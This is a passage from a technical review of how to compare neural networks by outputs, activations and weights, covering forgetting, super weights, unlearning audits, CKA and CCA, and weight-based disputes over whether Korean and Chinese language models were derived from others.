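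The relationship between forward KL and forgetting was weaker in language models. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic fit of forgetting against forward KL gave an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the lower value to measurement noise. The ranking in the table comes only from the small network, so it may not hold for large models.

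Later work finds that KL divergence only partly predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two across several language models and training methods, and notes that a larger divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that KL on the new task can stand in for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. In its experiments, penalising that KL did not prevent forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting, and suggests that damage to particular attention heads explains part of it. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, but fell less in larger models, so the effect of a given KL divergence can depend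 on model size.

The number of weights that change is an even less reliable guide. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's weights, a possible explanation for why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to the bfloat16 number format. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can only represent numbers 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. When the team repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

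### Super weights

In an extreme case, a language model can depend on one parameter out of billions to work at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a parameter in an early layer of Llama-7B and called it a super weight. The table compares the effect of setting it to zero with that of setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
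|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

If all these weights were the same size, removing the 7,000 would move the model about 84 times as far in Euclidean distance as removing the super weight. Yet removing the 7,000 did little harm, while removing the super weight left a model that produces gibberish.

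The super weight matters because it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one, which residual connections carry through all later layers. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to full stops, commas and words such as "the". Restoring only the enormous activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so that activation explains only part of the loss. Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list, and the positions were the same in the instruction-tuned versions they checked. A shared position may therefore be a clue to shared lineage, although they didn't test this.

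Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A drastic change in behaviour can therefore look moderate on some tests.

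Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen by size alone from five further models, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not all language models depend on super weights. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, so these five models may have super weights that a search by size missed. The result still shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

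They also trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in one type of layer raised accuracy to 64%.

### Weights that drift after behaviour settles

Late in training, a model's weights can keep changing while its outputs barely change. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures both changes in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares outputs using the log-probabilities each checkpoint assigns to 10,000 texts, a method from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025).

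Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between the weights and their starting point grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The KL divergence of the outputs grew more slowly, roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. When the number of steps increases tenfold, the squared weight distance therefore grows about tenfold, but the KL divergence grows only by a factor of about 1.6. The KL exponent was higher in larger models, reaching 0.33 in the largest.

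By the local rule, if the weights wandered equally in all directions, ½δᵀFδ would also grow in proportion to the number of steps. The much slower growth suggests that training limits movement along the directions that affect the outputs while letting the weights drift along the others. Kishino and colleagues point to permutation symmetries as a cause. But reordered copies of a network are usually far apart, so gradual drift is more likely to follow continuous symmetries, such as those from inserting matrices into attention heads, or directions that the inputs hardly use.

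They also measured typical KL divergences between models, in bits per byte of text.

| Comparison | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding to 8 bits | 0.44 |
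| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Two Pythia models trained from different seeds differed less in their outputs than a typical model and its copy rounded to 8 bits. Unrelated weights of equal norm are about 141% of that norm apart, whereas rounding to 8 bits moves a row of weights by only about 1% of its norm if the row's largest weight is four times the typical size. The comparison isn't controlled, because the seed and rounding results come from different models and 8-bit methods often round activations too. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that closer weights mean more similar behaviour.

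*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found more restricted movement in OpenCoder, a model trained to write programs. If its training steps were independent, the weights would travel a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, one layer's weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training. The model's behaviour settled even though the neurons responsible for it kept changing. The weights of those neurons moved about as far as randomly chosen weights in the same layer, so the distance moved couldn't be used to identify which neurons mattered.

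### Judging unlearning by distance

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance when someone has withdrawn permission to use their data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without those examples, but this takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods edit the existing weights instead, and some researchers have judged them by how close the edited weights come to those of a retrained model.

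This test can reject a model that has unlearned successfully, because retraining with a different seed usually leads to distant weights. Even with the same seed, leaving out one example could plausibly lead training to a different solution, as changing a single weight did in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. The distance is more meaningful in models with a single regularised optimum, such as softmax regression with a ridge penalty.

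The test can also accept a model that has unlearned nothing. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce almost identical weights. Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one parameter w, predicts w for every input and trains on squared error. The targets 1 and 3 then give the same average gradient as the targets 2 and 2, so the final value of w can't show whether the 3 was used.

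Thudi and colleagues developed a method they call forging. A dishonest model owner finds every step in the training log that used a deleted example and, for each one, searches for a batch without that example that gives nearly the same update. The owner can then claim that the unchanged model was trained without the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure that produced a model, and that an auditor has to check that procedure instead of the weights.

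The argument about forging concerns which data a model's owner used for training. People who want their data deleted may care more about whether the model can still reveal it, which forging does not prevent. Auditors can test for this using the model's outputs. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone tries to guess from the outputs whether an example was in the training data, often by using the fact that models are more confident on examples they were trained on. After successful unlearning, the attack should do no better on the deleted examples than on examples the model has never seen. However, a failed attack is weak evidence of unlearning, because a better attack might succeed.

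*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites work on membership inference and a 2024 paper, *Verification of machine unlearning is fragile*. Auditors rarely have a retrained model for comparison, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces closeness to such a model with a statistical test of whether the outputs are independent of the information to be removed. If the model also remains useful, passing this test implies that it approximates a retrained one.

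### Choosing the inputs and the divergence

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of symmetries, but the result depends on the measure. Besides KL divergence, a common choice is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models' most likely answers differ. The table compares four measures on single predictions with two possible answers.

| Old and new probabilities | Same top answer? | L2 distance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
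|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | No | 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| (0.60, 0.40) and (0.699, 0.301) | Yes | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| (0.90, 0.10) and (0.999, 0.001) | Yes | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The disagreement rate is nonzero only in the first row, although that row has the smallest change by every other measure. L2 distance is the same in the second and third rows, while forward KL is about 17 times as large in the third. Forward KL is large when the new model assigns almost no probability to an answer that had a substantial probability under the old one, and infinite if the new probability is exactly zero. This sensitivity may be part of why forward KL predicted forgetting so much better than L2 distance did.

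The choice of inputs can matter even more. In the linear model with variances of 1 and 0.0001, changing w₂ barely affects the output on typical inputs. If the model later receives inputs where x₂ has variance 1, the same change matters 10,000 times as much. Kishino and colleagues got nearly the same KL divergences from a second random sample of 10,000 texts (correlation 0.99), but they drew both samples from the same collection and didn't test texts from other domains.

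Random samples can also miss rare differences. If two models behave differently on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no such input.

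## Whether comparing internal activations avoids the problem

Comparing outputs shows whether two models behave alike on the chosen inputs, but not whether they reach their answers in the same way. To find out, researchers often run both networks on the same inputs and compare their hidden units' activations. This avoids some of the symmetries that make weight distances misleading, but others change the activations as well as the weights.

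### Similarity matrices and CKA

Suppose we run a network on n inputs and record the activations of one layer in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Comparing two such matrices entry by entry would be no better than comparing weights, because the columns come in an arbitrary order. Researchers therefore often compute the representational similarity matrix, XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. If Q is a permutation, rotation or reflection of the units, then

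(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so the similarity matrix doesn't change. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, which also makes it possible to compare layers of different widths.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, turns two similarity matrices into one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists it among the most widely used measures. After subtracting each unit's mean activation from its column,

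CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two networks' activations and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, treating each matrix as a long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying all of one network's activations by the same number doesn't affect it.

Multiplying different units by different numbers does affect it. An example with four inputs and three possible ReLU units shows this. Unit A outputs 2 on the first and second inputs, B on the first and third, and C on the first and fourth. Each unit outputs 0 on the other two inputs.

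| Units in one network | Units in the other | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B, A | 1 |
| A, B | A, A, B | 0.95 |
| A, B | 10A, B | 0.71 |
| 10A, B | A, 10B | 0.02 |
| 10A, B | 10A, C | 0.9999 |

In the first four rows, the two networks can compute exactly the same function, because the outgoing weights can compensate for any rescaling or duplication. In the last row, one network can use B where the other uses C, so their functions may differ, but the large activations of A hide the difference.

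In a transformer, the result also depends on which activations one compares. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse into an attention head changes the keys and queries, and therefore their CKA, but not the residual stream.

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sums of one network's units that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. It finds a perfect match in the first four rows of the table. Its result is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the activations, including unequal rescaling. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 500 images and 512 units, for example, CCA generally finds a perfect match between any two networks.

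They also argued that the relative sizes of activations carry information, because separately trained networks tend to vary most along similar directions. To test this, they trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, while variants of CCA did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test is good evidence that ordinary training produces consistent similarity matrices in such classifiers. It doesn't show that networks with a high CKA compute the same function, and it covered only networks trained on the same task.

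### When outputs determine the last hidden layer

In many softmax models, the outputs determine the last hidden state up to an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave a short proof. Let f(x) be the hidden state for input x, with M entries, and let g(y) be the row of output weights for class y. The model's probabilities are proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two classes A and B,

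log p(A|x) − log p(B|x) = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B))

Suppose a second model, with hidden state f′ and output rows g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand side must then be the same for both models. Choose M pairs of classes and put the differences between their output rows into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. This gives

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every input, so a single linear map converts one model's hidden states into the other's.

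The main condition is that the output rows are diverse enough for L and L′ to be invertible, which requires at least M + 1 classes. Language models usually have enough. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 768 numbers. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer has too few. With two classes and a two-dimensional hidden state, the probabilities depend on the hidden state's position along only one direction, so two models with the same outputs can have unrelated values along the other direction.

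The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, though the two models' earlier layers can have different architectures. The linear map need not be a rotation, so two models with identical outputs can have low CKA even when their CCA is exactly 1. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training.

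### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

The theorem about the last hidden layer requires the two models' output probabilities to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their hidden states are similar.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the classes' output vectors all have length ρ and are arranged around a circle, and each input's hidden state points closest to the vector of its correct class. The second model has the same vectors shuffled among the classes, and each hidden state moves with its class, keeping its length and its angle to the class vector. For some shuffles, no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. But as ρ grows,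 both models give the correct class a probability close to 1, and the KL divergence between them tends to zero. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

The models differ in which wrong answers they assign the most probability to, and KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one model gives three classes probabilities of 0.999, 0.000999 and 0.000001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.007, but each of the two swapped logits differs by 6.9 between the models.

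Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional hidden state. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one model, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. Their outputs differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this experiment shows that equally accurate models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

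They also proposed a distance between output distributions that does limit how different the hidden states can be. It compares log-probabilities relative to a reference class, after dividing by how much they vary across inputs. It makes a similar comparison across classes and takes the largest discrepancy. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a measure with a maximum of 1, is at most 2Mε. This guarantee is weak for large models. With M = 768, it is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00065. It was also too weak to be informative for the CIFAR-10 models. On small synthetic tasks, wider networks had closer distributions by this distance and more similar representations.

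A simpler distance also works. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, subtract the average logit for each input, which removes the softmax shift, and then take the root mean square distance d between the two models' logits. They proved that the average CCA correlation is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions the hidden state can produce. A KL divergence also limits d if every probability is at least some positive number τ, but only through

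d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL

With 50,304 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,304, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is more than 23 million.

The choice of measure matters in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence had an average CCA correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with about 0.77 for students trained to match its logits. The two groups had almost the same accuracy, at 48% and 49%. On a set of bird images, the teacher's hidden state encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could hardly recover these attributes from the KL-trained students but did much better with the logit-trained ones. However, the logit-trained students in the bird experiment were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from better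 optimisation.

### One function, many representations

Even when two networks compute the same function, the similarity matrix of an intermediate layer can be almost anything. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x. Multiplying a hidden unit's weights by 10 in W₁ and by 0.1 in W₂ leaves the function unchanged but changes the similarities between hidden states, just as rescaling changed the item similarities in the recommender models.

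Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden representations. They can also share a representation but compute different functions, since changing only W₂ changes the function and leaves the hidden layer as it was. Researchers call this combination a double dissociation.

Braun and colleagues described every set of weights that reaches the lowest training error in these networks, and took random walks through that set. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices rose and fell unpredictably during the walks, even though the functions they computed did not change. Another common test uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Its results depended mainly on which kind of solution the networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

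Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain, as with weight decay on any product of two matrices, and these do not change the similarity matrix. Minimising ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X now holds the inputs as columns, also gives a unique similarity matrix, though generally a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can still have somewhat different similarity matrices if training favoured small weight norms in one and small activation norms in the other.

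They also found that noise in the weights can push a network towards these solutions. It raises the loss by an amount that depends on each layer separately, and with suitably scaled noise the best solutions are exactly those that minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Good performance on new data doesn't favour these solutions, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't either, because such noise adds an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss.

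To show that the freedom extends beyond linear networks, they trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label, which shows how little the labels alone constrain the activations. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the elephants, and the original network, trained from small initial weights, had a similarity matrix that reflected the digit classes.

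### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Theiss and colleagues extended these results to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that, apart from reordering the units, all the symmetries in their catalogue change the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these operations. A feature is the list of one unit's activations on the chosen inputs. The similarity matrix is a sum with one term for each unit, so adding a feature adds a term, while duplicating or scaling one changes how much its term counts.

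Their main example is XOR, a task with four inputs in which the network must detect whether two numbers, each 1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units, of which 296 reached almost zero loss. Nearly all of these fell into six types, which form two families. Networks in one family depend only on the difference between the two numbers, while those in the other depend only on their sum. With s = (x₂ − x₁)/2 and t = (x₁ + x₂)/2, rescaled versions of one network from each family are

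P: 2ReLU(s) − ReLU(s + 1) + ½

R: ReLU(t + 1) − 2ReLU(t) − ½

Both output ½ when the signs differ and −½ when the signs match, but they compute different functions elsewhere. The last column of the table shows P with a third unit, 10ReLU(t + 1), whose outgoing weight is zero.

| Input | Hidden units of P | Hidden units of R | P with a third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
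| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| (−1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 2, 10 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 1, 20 |

Researchers often compare similarity matrices by correlating their entries for pairs of different inputs. The matrices of P and R have a correlation of −0.03. The enlarged version of P computes exactly the same function as P, but its matrix has a correlation of −0.02 with P's and above 0.999 with R's. Anyone who judged by these matrices would conclude that the enlarged version works like R.

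Theiss and colleagues explain such cases by splitting the similarity matrix of a ReLU network into two parts. The essential part comes from units whose folds appear in the network's function, and every equivalent network must have at least one unit for each of those folds. The auxiliary part comes from units that cancel out, have no effect on the output, or add only a constant. In the enlarged network, the auxiliary part comes entirely from the third unit and is much larger than the essential part.

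Wider networks have more room for auxiliary units. For any reference pattern, such as recordings from a brain, the range of correlations that equivalent networks can reach grows with width up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. At that limit, the range runs from almost −1 to almost 1 if no input is a weighted average of the others, even allowing negative weights. This is typical of a small set of images with many pixels. For 100 such images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are always enough to reach this range.

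These results show what is possible but don't measure how often training produces large auxiliary parts. Even so, they imply that a high correlation with a reference pattern is weak evidence of a shared computation unless something else limits the auxiliary units.

### When minimum norm restores a unique geometry

Minimising the sum of squared weights can provide that limit. Among ReLU networks that compute the same function, it removes the units that contribute nothing, and the auxiliary part with them. It also makes each fold count in the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. It still allows some splits of a unit into copies, but these don't change the matrix, because the copies' terms add up to the original term.

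Two units with opposite incoming weights and biases share a fold but are active on opposite sides of it, and a network can sometimes still use either. Theiss and colleagues proved that the similarity matrix is unique if the layer is wide enough to reach the smallest possible norm and a linear independence condition holds. For a network with one output, the condition is that multiplying each fold's incoming weights and bias by its outgoing weight gives linearly independent vectors. All six types of XOR network meet both requirements.

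Minimum norm leaves at least two similarity matrices for the triangular bump ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). Multiplying each hidden unit's input weight and bias by its output weight gives the vectors (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1). Because these add up to zero, the mirror-image network ReLU(−x + 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1) computes the same function, and it has the same norm. But the hidden units of the first network are all active at x = 2 and all inactive at x = −2, and the reverse holds for the mirror image.

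Practitioners can't count on training to reach the minimum either, as Laurent and colleagues found with their image classifiers. Weight decay probably brings the similarity matrices of equivalent networks closer together, but experiments are needed to determine how close.

### Comparing where units are active

Another approach is to ignore the size of a ReLU unit's activations and record only the set of inputs on which it is active. Rescaling a unit by a positive number doesn't change this set. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, measures the difference between two units by the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of inputs that activate both units divided by the number that activate at least one. An assignment algorithm then pairs the units of two layers to minimize the average distance. To save time on large layers, the method estimates the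 distances from short random summaries called MinHash signatures.

Kutomanov tested the measure on one pair of networks with 32 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. Over 16,000 points, the average distance between paired units was 0.156, or 0.170 with the random summaries, which Kutomanov interprets as a relatively high similarity. Distances for individual pairs ranged from 0.005, or almost identical, to 0.82.

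The test has no baseline, and chance could explain much of the similarity. In an untrained network with zero biases, each unit is active on one side of a line through the origin. If the lines have random directions, two such layers of 32 units would be only about 0.2 apart after the best pairing, by a rough calculation. An average of 0.156 is therefore weak evidence that the trained networks learned similar features.

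The measure also shares some of CKA's weaknesses. An active unit with an outgoing weight of zero counts as much as one the network depends on. The two versions of the triangular bump compute the same function, but on inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10 the distance between them is 0.97 out of a maximum of 1.

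## Comparing and clustering models by their weights

Outputs and activations are evidence of what two models do, but weights are often better evidence of where a model came from, because unrelated models almost never end up with similar weights by accident. Two lists of n independent random numbers with mean zero typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√n. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that is ±0.00024, so even a similarity of 0.01 is about 41 times the typical chance value. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. If it moves a matrix by 5% of its norm, at right angles to the original, the similarity between parent and child is still 0.999.

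Small networks trained from scratch also stay near their own starting points. For each of two architectures, *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) clustered 250 models saved at different stages of several training runs. Each cluster contained exactly one run, and distances between clusters were much larger than those within them.

Close weights are therefore strong evidence that two models share an origin, but distant weights are much weaker evidence that they don't, because anyone can shuffle or rotate a copied model's weights without changing what it computes. Close weights are still hard to interpret without a baseline for how similar unrelated models are on the same scale. A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 arose because this baseline was missing.

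### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, accused the company Upstage of deriving its language model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build independent Korean models, and the first elimination round was about two weeks away. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, a derived model would have broken the project's requirement that teams train from scratch.

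Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation gains, the learned numbers that multiply each entry of the residual stream after normalisation. The similarity was 96.8% in certain sections according to Asia Business Daily, and 0.99 according to Sionic AI's own repository.

Upstage replied the next day with a public verification session in Seoul, which it also streamed on YouTube. About 70 industry and government officials attended, Digital Today reported. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed them training logs and checkpoints and made three further arguments. He said that gains are similar in all language models, so a high cosine similarity between them is not a sign of copying, and that gains make up only about 0.0004% of the model. He also said that the two models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, share only about 80,000 of Solar's 196,000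 entries, or 41%, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%.

Kim was right about the cosine, as Sionic AI later confirmed. The 0.0004% figure also fits the architecture, since two sets of 4,096 gains in each of 48 layers come to 393,216 numbers out of 100 billion. Kim also said that the other 99.9996% of Solar was completely different from other models, but a comparison of gains can't show that. The tokenizer is weak evidence too, because a developer can replace a copied model's tokenizer and retrain the embeddings. The logs and checkpoints are the strongest part of the defence, because a model trained from scratch should have near-random early checkpoints that perform badly, while a derivative would perform well from the start.

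Ko apologised on January 3, saying he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before further internal checks and cross-checks. The science minister, Baek Kyunghoon, thanked both chief executives and said that rigorous verification strengthens innovation.

### Why unrelated gains look alike

Training usually starts every gain at 1, and most gains stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if their patterns are unrelated. Suppose one model's gains have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, the other's have m₂ and s₂, and the deviations from the two means are unrelated. The cosine similarity is then about

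1/√((1 + s₁²/m₁²)(1 + s₂²/m₂²))

If two models' gains are uncorrelated and the standard deviation is 23% of the mean in both, their cosine similarity is 0.95. It can be just as high when the patterns are opposite. The gains (0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2) also have a similarity of 0.95, although every gain above average in one list is below average in the other.

Subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine removes this shared offset and gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is −1 in the example. Sionic AI, the accuser's company, repeated its comparison this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and added two models as a baseline: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

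| Models | Raw cosine | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The raw cosine between Solar and GLM ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across layers, but Phi, an unrelated model, was more similar to both than they were to each other. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance, so the centred values for Solar are as expected for an unrelated model.

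Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar had inherited its gains from GLM, matching layers should have been much more similar than mismatched ones. The average raw cosine was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for the rest. After centring, the averages were 0.013 and 0.011.

The near-perfect correlation between GLM and INTELLECT-3 is more meaningful because fine-tuning did not leave the gains frozen. It changed more than 90% of the gains in the first three layers and fewer than 10% of those from the fourteenth layer on, though only by tiny amounts.

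Subtracting the mean gain is a statistical correction for a feature that nearly all models share. Unlike subtracting the mean row of an output matrix, it doesn't remove a symmetry. The mean row has no effect on a softmax model's predictions, but adding a constant to every gain changes the function. For example, raising the gains (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) reduces the ratio between them from 3 to 1.67.

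A low centred correlation doesn't prove independence either. Reordering the entries of a copied model's residual stream would shuffle its gains, bringing the centred correlation close to zero while hardly changing the raw cosine. Folding the gains into the next weight matrices sets every gain to 1, so any two models treated this way would have a raw cosine of exactly 1 and an undefined centred correlation. Sionic AI concluded that comparing gains alone isn't enough to determine whether one model derives from another, and recommended methods that use more of the model.

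### Naver's vision encoder and Huawei's Pangu

In the same Korean project, a high similarity between weights did reflect copying. Naver Cloud acknowledged that its model used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, including the encoder's weights. A vision encoder is the component that turns images into vectors. The two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.5%, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026).

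If that figure covers the encoder's weight matrices, a shared offset can't explain it. The entries of such matrices are usually scattered around zero, so unrelated matrices would have a similarity close to 0. Weights of equal norm with a cosine similarity of 0.995 differ by only about 10% of that norm, which is what light further training of a copy would produce.

Naver said it had its own comparable technology and had chosen Qwen's encoder for compatibility and optimisation. The licence permitted using the encoder, so the dispute was about whether a model with a foreign component counted as independent. According to AJP, some in the industry read the project's guidelines as requiring domestic design and pretraining but allowing some external components. Naver has since built its own encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, which it described in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

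Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used more indirect evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* to argue that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its layers and training further. They computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gave four curves per model, each showing how the spread of one kind of matrix changes with depth. They then correlated the curves of different models.

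Between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.87 for queries, 0.93 for keys, 0.94 for values and 0.97 for outputs, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known parent, such as NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, also had nearly the same curves as that parent. The curves remained very similar in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

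Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim in July 2025 and said it had not built the model by further training another company's model.

The correlation is unusual, but it's hard to say how unusual. Unrelated models already have clearly positive correlations, probably because the spread of their weights tends to vary similarly with depth. Any two quantities that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The usual p-value for a correlation treats the layers as independent observations, so it exaggerates the evidence when neighbouring layers have similar values. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, many of them from the same family, which is too few to estimate how often independent developers would reach 0.927 by chance.

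The method also reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number. If Huawei had copied the layers, individual hidden units or attention heads should still match, and testing for those matches would be much more decisive than comparing curves. Dissimilar curves would be only weak evidence against copying, because two of the four curves can be changed without changing the function, by multiplying each layer's keys by a number chosen for that layer and dividing its queries by the same number.

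### Using permutations as the baseline

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, computed the missing baseline exactly, using the permutation symmetry that otherwise makes weight distances hard to interpret. Their null hypothesis is that two models come from independent random initialisations, so models count as independent even if they share training data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

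The usual initialisations treat all the units of a layer alike, so model A's training was just as likely to start from the same random weights with the hidden units in a different order. Gradient descent and Adam also treat the units alike, so training from that start would have produced the same final network with its units in that different order. Every reordered copy of A is therefore as likely an outcome of training as A itself.

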